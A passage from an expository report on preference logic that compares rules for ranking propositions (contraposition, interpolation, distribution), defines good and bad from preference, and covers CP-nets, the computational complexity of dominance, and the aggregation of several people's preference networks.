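Averaging satisfies neither half. If the two northern flats are equally likely, the tenant prefers "one of the northern flats", worth 5, to the southern flat, worth 4, but she does not prefer the worse northern flat, worth 1. The converse can also fail when propositions overlap. If we add a fourth, equally likely box containing $4 to the contestant's three, p and q are each worth $4.50, which is better than getting the fourth box, but "p or q" is worth only $3, which is worse.

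Ceteris paribus preferences can violate distribution even when the propositions exclude each other, if some combinations are missing. Suppose the tenant's only options are ranked cat in flat ≻ rabbit in flat ≻ dog in house ≻ cat in house. When we compare "a dog or a cat" with a rabbit, the most similar pair is the cat and the rabbit in the flat, so "a dog or a cat" is better, even though she prefers a rabbit to a dog.

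Bengt Hansson (1968) made the main case against distribution in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*. (He is not the Sven Ove Hansson whose work on combinative preferences appears throughout this report.) He proved some consequences of several distributive axioms from the systems of Halldén, von Wright and others, and found these consequences too peculiar to fit what the axioms were supposed to express. He concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if at all.

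A system by the logician Richard Martin, from 1963, shows how peculiar such consequences can be. Martin accepted contraposition. He also accepted a principle stronger than one direction of distribution: if p ≻ r or q ≻ r, then (p ∨ q) ≻ r. By itself, this implies that a student who prefers a distinction to an ordinary pass also prefers "a distinction or a fail" to an ordinary pass. Cvetković shows that a further result follows when we add contraposition. Take someone who would rather win $100 than $70:

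1. $100 ≻ $70.
2. By contraposition, "not $70" ≻ "not $100".
3. By Martin's principle, "not $70 or not $80" ≻ "not $100".
4. By contraposition, $100 ≻ "$70 and $80".

She would have to prefer $100 to both smaller prizes together, which come to $150.

Distribution may still be useful despite these examples. Bengt Hansson allowed that the axioms he rejected might suit special systems of preference, and he suggested that many would become plausible if restricted by conditions that need concepts such as possibility or probability. The tests above support his suggestion. Interpolation under averaging needs the condition that p and q cannot both be true, and one way to make contraposition valid is to require that they be equally likely. Neither condition can be stated with "not", "and" and "or" alone.

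### Disagreement about value or about "prefer"

Von Wright complained that logicians had rejected almost every principle that other logicians had proposed as fundamental. Suzuki (2010) quotes this remark in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, along with an explanation by the philosopher John Mullen. According to Mullen, logicians had tested their principles against intuition, but intuitions differ, and fields such as ethics, consumer theory and game theory need preferences with different properties.

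If two people agree on how good and how likely each alternative is but disagree about whether p is better than q, they must mean different things by the comparison. Their disagreement is about the word "prefer", not about value. The student's case is an example. With the values fixed at 10, 9 and 0, "no ordinary pass" is better than "no distinction" on the "p without q" reading, because that reading compares a distinction with an ordinary pass. On the news reading it is worse.

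Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa's 1966 objections are less clear-cut. They held that the existence of happy Americans is intrinsically better than the existence of stones, because it involves pleasure and no displeasure, while the existence of stones involves neither. But they denied that the absence of stones is better than the absence of happy Americans, since neither absence involves pleasure or displeasure.

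They rejected the "p without q" translation for similar reasons. Let p be "there are not three happy Greeks" and q be "there are two unhappy Romans". They considered p better than q because q involves displeasure and p does not. But the translation compares having neither group with having both, and they thought having both was better.

Von Wright was unconvinced by such counterexamples, but he could agree with Chisholm and Sosa about which of these situations are better. He compares whole situations in which one thing is present and the other absent, whereas they value a state of affairs by the pleasure and displeasure it guarantees. Much of this dispute is therefore also about meaning. But part of it is about value, since someone who thinks the absence of happy people is bad in itself will reject Chisholm and Sosa's premise that this absence is neutral.

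Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, blamed the lack of consensus on a failure to separate several concepts of preference. He gave two definitions of what it means to prefer p to q in given circumstances. As Cvetković words them, they are:

- Every alternative with p and not q is better than every alternative with q and not p.
- Some alternative with p is better than some alternative with q, and no alternative with q is better than any alternative with p.

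Von Wright considered both definitions reasonable and thought that we could not choose between them on logical grounds. But they can differ on contraposition, so we have to choose one before we can argue about whether contraposition holds. Suppose someone ranks "dog only" ≻ "both" ≻ "cat only" ≻ "neither". She prefers a dog to a cat under both definitions. Under the first, she must also prefer having no cat to having no dog. Under the second she does not, because "cat only", an alternative without a dog, is better than "neither", an alternative without a cat.

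### How the rules and systems compare

The table assumes a complete ranking of finitely many alternatives. The fourth and fifth rules include Hansson's repair.

| Rule for comparing p with q | Contraposition | Interpolation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every p-alternative against every q-alternative | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Best against best | Fails | Holds | Holds on the right only |
| Worst against worst | Fails | Holds | Holds on the left only |
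| Every "p without q" against every "q without p" | Holds if neither entails the other | Holds if p and q are exclusive | Holds if p, q and r are exclusive |
| Ceteris paribus | Holds if neither entails the other | Holds if p and q are exclusive | Holds if p, q and r are exclusive and no combination is missing |
| Jeffrey's average | Holds if p and q are equally likely, or on opposite sides of the overall average | Holds if p and q are exclusive | Fails |

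The student's results also show why contraposition fails in the second and third rows. She prefers an ordinary pass to a fail, but "no fail" and "no ordinary pass" both leave a distinction as the best possibility, so comparing best alternatives ranks them equally. She also prefers a distinction to an ordinary pass, but "no distinction" and "no ordinary pass" both leave a fail as the worst possibility, so comparing worst alternatives ranks them equally.

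Published comparisons of the historical systems need checking. Suzuki (2008), in *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics*, gives a table of which principles are provable in the systems of von Wright, Martin, and Chisholm and Sosa, and the 2010 paper repeats it. At least three entries conflict with the principles of those systems:

- The table denies contraposition to von Wright but grants him the "p without q" translation, from which contraposition follows in two lines. Suzuki states both principles for weak preference, but this makes no difference, because both statements still reduce to the same comparison.
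- It denies Martin the principle that if p ≻ r and q ≻ r, then (p ∨ q) ≻ r. Martin's own principle needs only one of the two premises, so this one follows at once.
- It grants von Wright the principle that if neither p nor q is better than r, then "p or q" is not better than r either. Suppose a woman thinks a rabbit is wonderful with one other animal and miserable alone, and ranks dogs and cats without a rabbit in between. On von Wright's reading, "a dog or a cat" is better than a rabbit, because he compares dogs and cats without a rabbit to a rabbit alone. But a dog is not better than a rabbit, because it would have to be better even if she already had a cat. For the same reason, a cat is not better than a rabbit.

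Von Wright's principles are not closed under substitution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on preference logic warns, but this does not defend the first entry. The failure comes from his principle of amplification, which says that a preference for p over q must hold both with and without any further feature r. If we replace r with p, we must consider a case of "p and not p". The proof of contraposition does not use amplification. It only applies the translation to negated propositions, which is a normal step in von Wright's method.

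Suzuki also proposes a new logic based on expected value, and states that contraposition is provable in it for propositions that exclude each other. The student's case is a counterexample, since a distinction and an ordinary pass exclude each other. One of the logic's rules of inference is also too strong, because it makes every proposition at least as good as anything it entails. Getting the empty left box would then be at least as good as getting one of the three boxes.

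Cvetković reports that von Wright's 1972 system replaced transitivity with a "principle of value comparability", on which if p ≻ q, then for any r, either p ≻ r or r ≻ q. The principle fails for ceteris paribus preferences. The woman who prefers a dog only if she has a garden prefers a dog with a $10 voucher to a dog without one, but she has no general preference between a cat and either of them. Von Wright avoids the problem in his own summary, where he assumes a connected ranking only for possible worlds and says that ceteris paribus preferences between states of affairs do not form a linear order. He thought that overlooking this caused much of the confusion in the subject.

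The final table gives the status of each principle in the main systems. "Strict interpolation" is the version in Bolker's averaging axiom.

| System | Contraposition | "p without q" translation | Strict interpolation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halldén's Theory A | Theorem | Postulate | Conflicts with contraposition | Not a postulate |
| Von Wright (1963) | Follows from the translation | Basic principle | Conflicts with contraposition | Only after removing overlaps |
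| Martin | Axiom | Not an axiom | Conflicts with contraposition | One direction on each side |
| Chisholm and Sosa | Rejected | Rejected | Not an axiom | Not an axiom |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Fails | Fails for overlapping propositions | Axiom | Fails |

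## What each kind of preference can express

Combinative preferences have the larger vocabulary because we can negate and combine the things they compare. This doesn't settle whether they carry more information about what a person wants or the same information in fewer words.

### "Good" and "bad"

A ranking of four flats shows which are better than others, but the best one may still be bad. We can define "good" and "bad" from preference alone if we can also compare states of affairs with their negations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives two definitions that rely on such comparisons. In 1919, A. P. Brogan counted p as good if p is better than ¬p, and as bad if ¬p is better than p. Chisholm and Sosa first defined a state of affairs as indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. They then counted a state as good if it is better than some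 indifferent state, and as bad if some indifferent state is better than it.

The state "there are no unhappy Romans" is good by Brogan's definition but not by Chisholm and Sosa's. Chisholm and Sosa value a state by the pleasure and displeasure it guarantees. This state is better than its negation, which guarantees displeasure, and Brogan's definition requires only that. But it guarantees no pleasure, so it is no better than the existence of stones, which Chisholm and Sosa regard as indifferent. Their definition requires a good state to be better than an indifferent one.

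Under Jeffrey's formula, the definitions nearly coincide. A proposition is better than its negation exactly when it is worth more than the overall average, which is 8.2 for the student waiting for her exam result. An indifferent proposition would have to be worth exactly 8.2, but the only propositions about her result worth that much are those certain to be true. Chisholm and Sosa's definition then implies that even a distinction is not good. If she also considers an unrelated coin toss, "the coin lands heads" and its negation are both worth 8.2, so a distinction is good under both definitions.

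Gaps in preferences cause more trouble. The encyclopedia's wording requires an indifferent state to be neither better nor worse than its negation, while its formula requires the two to be equal in value. The woman in the earlier example will have one pet and prefers a dog only if she has a garden. She would also like a $10 voucher, but it never changes which pet she prefers. If we hold the garden fixed, "a dog with a voucher" is neither better nor worse than its negation, and the same is true of "a dog without a voucher". Both are therefore indifferent under the encyclopedia's wording. But she prefers the first to the second, so the first is both indifferent and good, and the second is both indifferent and bad.

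The formula avoids this result because she judges neither state equal in value to its negation. But few states may count as indifferent, and if none do, the formula classifies nothing as good or bad, however strong her preferences are. Brogan's definition works better with incomplete preferences. It leaves some propositions unclassified, but it never classifies one as both good and bad, because strict preference holds in only one direction.

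To rule out states that are both good and bad, Chisholm and Sosa need all indifferent states to be equally good, or at least unranked against each other. Halldén's Theory B has a theorem to this effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic explains. Suppose p and q are each equal in value to their own negations, and p ≻ q. By contraposition, ¬q ≻ ¬p. Since q is equal in value to ¬q and p to ¬p, we get q ≻ p, which contradicts p ≻ q. Chisholm and Sosa reject contraposition, so they need another way to prove the result.

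We can also define preference from "good" without negating the alternatives. In 1982, Johan van Benthem proposed that x is better than y if, when only the two are compared, x is good and y is not. He gave a matching definition on which x is better if y is bad and x is not. The two definitions disagree when x is good and y is neither good nor bad, because x is then better only under the first. Hansson and Fenrong Liu proposed in 2014 that x is better if it is better under either definition. A tenant can therefore call a flat good without negating anything, but only relative to a particular list of flats.

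### Whether combinative preferences add information

Suppose a woman ranks both pets ≻ dog only ≻ cat only ≻ neither, and we compare propositions by a rule that uses only this order. The four alternatives form 15 non-empty sets, which give 105 pairs of propositions. Her six comparisons of alternatives determine the rule's result for every pair. They are not enough for Jeffrey's rule, which also uses probabilities and how much she values each alternative.

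We can usually recover the ranking from the combinative preferences too. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010) point out in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* that a preference between two complete descriptions corresponds directly to a preference between two alternatives. For example, "a dog and no cat" is true in only one of the woman's four alternatives, so it makes no difference whether a rule looks at the best, the worst or every alternative in which it is true.

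This works only if the rule compares the two alternatives. A rule that held the garden fixed in every comparison would never compare a home with a garden to a home without one, so that part of the ranking would be lost. Von Wright's rule avoids this problem because it holds fixed only the features that neither description mentions, and complete descriptions mention every feature.

Formally, we can reduce combinative preferences to exclusionary ones, and with a suitable rule we can also derive exclusionary preferences from combinative ones. But the reduction assumes that the person has a ranking of the alternatives. If she knows only that she likes dogs better than cats, many rankings fit that preference, and there may be no fact about which of them is hers.

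### A language for general preferences

Van Benthem and colleagues show how to define general preferences in a small modal language, which is a logic with operators for what is true in other possible situations. Each sentence is true or false at a particular alternative. Besides the usual "not" and "and", the language has three operators:

- ◇≤φ: φ is true in some alternative at least as good as this one.
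- ◇<φ: φ is true in some alternative strictly better than this one.
- Eφ: φ is true in some alternative, wherever it is in the ranking.

We write Aφ for "φ is true in every alternative", which is the same as ¬E¬φ. With this we can define several of the rules for comparing propositions.

| General preference | Definition |
|---|---|
| Some dog alternative is better than some cat alternative | E(cat ∧ ◇< dog) |
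| For every cat alternative, some dog alternative is at least as good | A(cat → ◇≤ dog) |
| Every dog alternative is better than every cat alternative | A(dog → ¬◇≤ cat) |

The last definition is correct only for complete rankings. It requires that no cat alternative be at least as good as any dog alternative, which is weaker than requiring every dog alternative to be better than every cat alternative. For example, the tenant's flat c is not at least as good as flat b, but b is not better than c either.

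No other formula would repair the definition. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that when a ranking has gaps, their language cannot define four of the eight comparisons they consider. For example, suppose one ranking has a cat alternative and a dog alternative above it, and a second ranking consists of two copies of the first, with nothing in one copy ranked against anything in the other. Every dog alternative is better than every cat alternative in the first ranking but not in the second. Yet the same sentences of their language are true in both, because the operators ◇≤ and ◇< can reach only alternatives that are ranked above the current one, and E ignores the ranking.

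Van Benthem and colleagues represent ceteris paribus preferences by giving each operator its own list of sentences to hold fixed. If the list is finite, we can translate these operators into ones without lists by writing out every combination of truth values. With eight sentences held fixed, that takes 256 cases. "Other things being equal" then adds no expressive power, but it makes the formulas much shorter.

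### Conditional preference networks

Brevity matters most when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features produce 523,776 pairs of alternatives. The statement "a balcony is better than no balcony, other things being equal" settles 512 of them, one for each combination of the other nine features. If the tenant makes one such statement about each feature, she settles 5,120 pairs directly. Transitivity raises this to 58,025, about 11% of all pairs, because a flat is better than any other that has only some of its desirable features.

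But a preference about one feature often depends on another feature. Computer scientists represent such preferences with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A network has a node for each feature, an arrow from one feature to another if preferences about the second depend on the first, and a table for each feature that lists the preferences about it. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a diner choosing a three-part meal.

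| Part of the meal | Depends on | Preference, other things being equal |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Nothing | Meat over fish |
| Soup | Main course | With meat, fish soup; with fish, vegetable soup |
| Wine | Soup | With fish soup, white; with vegetable soup, red |

There are eight possible menus and 28 pairs. The tables directly settle the 12 pairs in which the menus differ in one part. To compare other menus, we look for a chain of single changes, each of which the tables count as an improvement. For example, this chain shows that meat with fish soup and red wine is better than fish with fish soup and white wine:

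1. Start with fish, fish soup and white wine.
2. Change the soup to vegetable, which she prefers with fish.
3. Change the wine to red, which she prefers with vegetable soup.
4. Change the main course to meat, which she always prefers.
5. Change the soup back to fish, which she prefers with meat.

The two menus have the same soup, but the chain has to change the soup and then change it back, because red wine is an improvement only with vegetable soup. Chains like this settle another 15 pairs, which leaves one pair open.

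Finding the best menu is much easier. We start with the main course and follow the arrows, choosing the preferred value each time. This gives meat, fish soup and white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, we fix the main course as fish and continue as before, which gives vegetable soup and red wine. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of features, as long as the arrows do not form a cycle.

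The tables also imply that, with meat, getting the soup right matters more to the diner than getting the wine right, though she never said so and may not have noticed. She prefers fish soup with meat whatever the wine. So if she has vegetable soup and red wine, changing the soup to fish is an improvement, even though red is the right wine for vegetable soup and the wrong one for fish soup.

### Gaps in the description and gaps in the person

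The pair left open consists of these menus:

- Meat, vegetable soup and white wine, which has the better main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup.
- Fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which has the worse main course but the right soup and wine to go with it.

No chain of improvements leads from either menu to the other. The music listener's two preferences also left some options unranked. A tenant may prefer having a balcony to not having one, and having a second bathroom to not having one, but these preferences don't rank a flat with only the balcony against a flat with only the second bathroom. This is why ten statements about separate features leave 89% of the pairs unranked.

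Such a gap is in the description, not necessarily in the person's preferences. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the diner has a complete ranking, and they count one menu as better only if it is better in every complete ranking that fits her tables. Two strict rankings fit them, and these differ only in the order of the two menus above. Her tables would be the same whether she knows which of those menus she prefers or, as with law and music, is unable to say.

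Logicians can express this difference, though not by comparing one menu with another. Bienvenu and colleagues assume complete rankings, so in their logic it follows that at least one of the two menus is at least as good as the other, but not which. Van Benthem and colleagues allow gaps, so in their logic not even that follows. Anyone who uses the tables to choose a meal should ask the diner about the open pair, because treating it as a tie would assume that she judged the two equally good, which she has not done.

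Ties can even make a network inconsistent. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can illustrate with clothes. A man does not mind whether his jacket is black or grey, but he wants his trousers to match. He might report that the two jackets are equally good, other things being equal. His preferences would then run in a circle:

all black ≻ black jacket, grey trousers ∼ all grey ≻ grey jacket, black trousers ∼ all black

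He was wrong to report indifference. "Equally good, other things being equal" means equally good whatever trousers he is wearing, but he prefers the black jacket with black trousers and the grey jacket with grey ones. He has no general preference about jackets, for the same reason that the woman who may or may not have a garden has none about pets.

### How hard it is to compare two alternatives

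A program could try every chain of improvements for three courses, but the number of alternatives doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. Computer scientists call deciding whether one alternative beats another the "dominance" problem. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), dominance is NP-hard even for networks without cycles, though some special cases are easy. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions we can check quickly, and no known method solves them quickly in all cases.

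*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that dominance is PSPACE-complete if the arrows can form a cycle. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof translates planning problems into networks. A planner looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and each action is possible only under certain conditions. Similarly, changing the wine to red is an improvement only under certain conditions.

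Preferences can also form cycles, so a second problem, called consistency, is to decide whether they imply that any alternative is better than itself. Bienvenu and colleagues extended both results to von Wright's logic.

| Language | Dominance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without cycles | NP-hard | Guaranteed |
| Networks that may have cycles | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Von Wright's logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
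| Lists of every–every comparisons between simple combinations of features | Easy | Easy |

Von Wright's own method for testing consistency needs exponentially growing memory, which is far more than necessary. Testing consistency in the full modal language of van Benthem and colleagues is harder still. It is NEXPTIME-hard, which most computer scientists believe puts it beyond PSPACE.

Every–every comparisons (the bottom row) are easy to compute with because they hold nothing fixed. For the same reason, Doyle and Wellman found them too strong to express what people mean when they describe their preferences.

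### Rankings that the networks cannot express

Networks without cycles also cannot represent some ordinary preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Her preferences are consistent, but they form a cycle because each choice depends on the other. In a network without cycles, the preference over at least one of the two features must not depend on the other.

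With two yes-or-no features, there are 24 strict rankings of the four alternatives, and 16 fit some network without cycles. The other eight rank the alternatives as this diner does, with both matching combinations above both mismatched ones, or the reverse. The share of rankings that fit shrinks exponentially as features are added. Boutilier and colleagues still limit most of their theory to networks without cycles, because they found it difficult to think of natural examples with cycles. They suggest merging features that depend on each other, so that "meat with red" becomes one value of a single feature. Merging removes the cycle, but the merged feature needs a longer table.

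If cycles are allowed, a network can record any strict preference between alternatives that differ in a single feature, but it still cannot express every ranking. Bienvenu and colleagues imagine an online shopper who would rather buy both an outgoing and a return flight than neither, and would rather buy neither than just one. A network can record that one flight alone is worse than both and worse than neither. It cannot record that both are better than neither, because those alternatives differ in two features, and changing one feature at a time means passing through the worst case, a single flight.

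To express the shopper's preference, we must compare combinations directly. In the logic of Bienvenu and colleagues, each basic statement contains two descriptions and a list of features. It means that every alternative fitting the first description is better than every alternative that fits the second and matches it on the listed features. If the list is empty, the statement is an every–every comparison. If the list contains every feature the descriptions don't mention, the statement is a ceteris paribus preference. The shopper can use an empty list for the flights, which matter most to her, and a ceteris paribus preference for a book she wants whether or not she travels.

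### Combining several people's networks

In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) study how to merge several people's preferences into one network. They measure the disagreement between two networks by counting the pairs of alternatives that differ in one feature and that the networks rank in opposite orders. A merged network with the least total disagreement may need exponentially large tables, so no fast method can always produce one.

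A simple method often comes close to the minimum total disagreement. For each feature, it chooses the person's table that disagrees least with everyone else's. Ali and colleagues proved that the resulting total is at most 4/3 of the minimum if each feature depends on at most one other, as in the three-part meal. For networks in general, the method guarantees only that the total is at most twice the minimum. This measure of disagreement would count only 12 of the 28 pairs of menus, ignoring the comparisons that need a chain.

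Because the method chooses each table separately, it can combine one person's table for wine with another's for food and create a cycle that neither person's network contained. The merged preferences may then be inconsistent. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) study a language that includes these networks and how to restore consistency in it by discarding some statements. One aim is to discard the fewest statements, and another is to lose the fewest comparisons between alternatives. Both problems are NP-complete, even given a full map of which alternatives the statements rank above which others.

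Discarding the fewest statements can conflict with keeping the most comparisons, because one statement may support many comparisons and another only a few. In tests on artificially generated preferences, discarding the fewest statements was a good compromise, and then also trying to keep the most comparisons saved few more.
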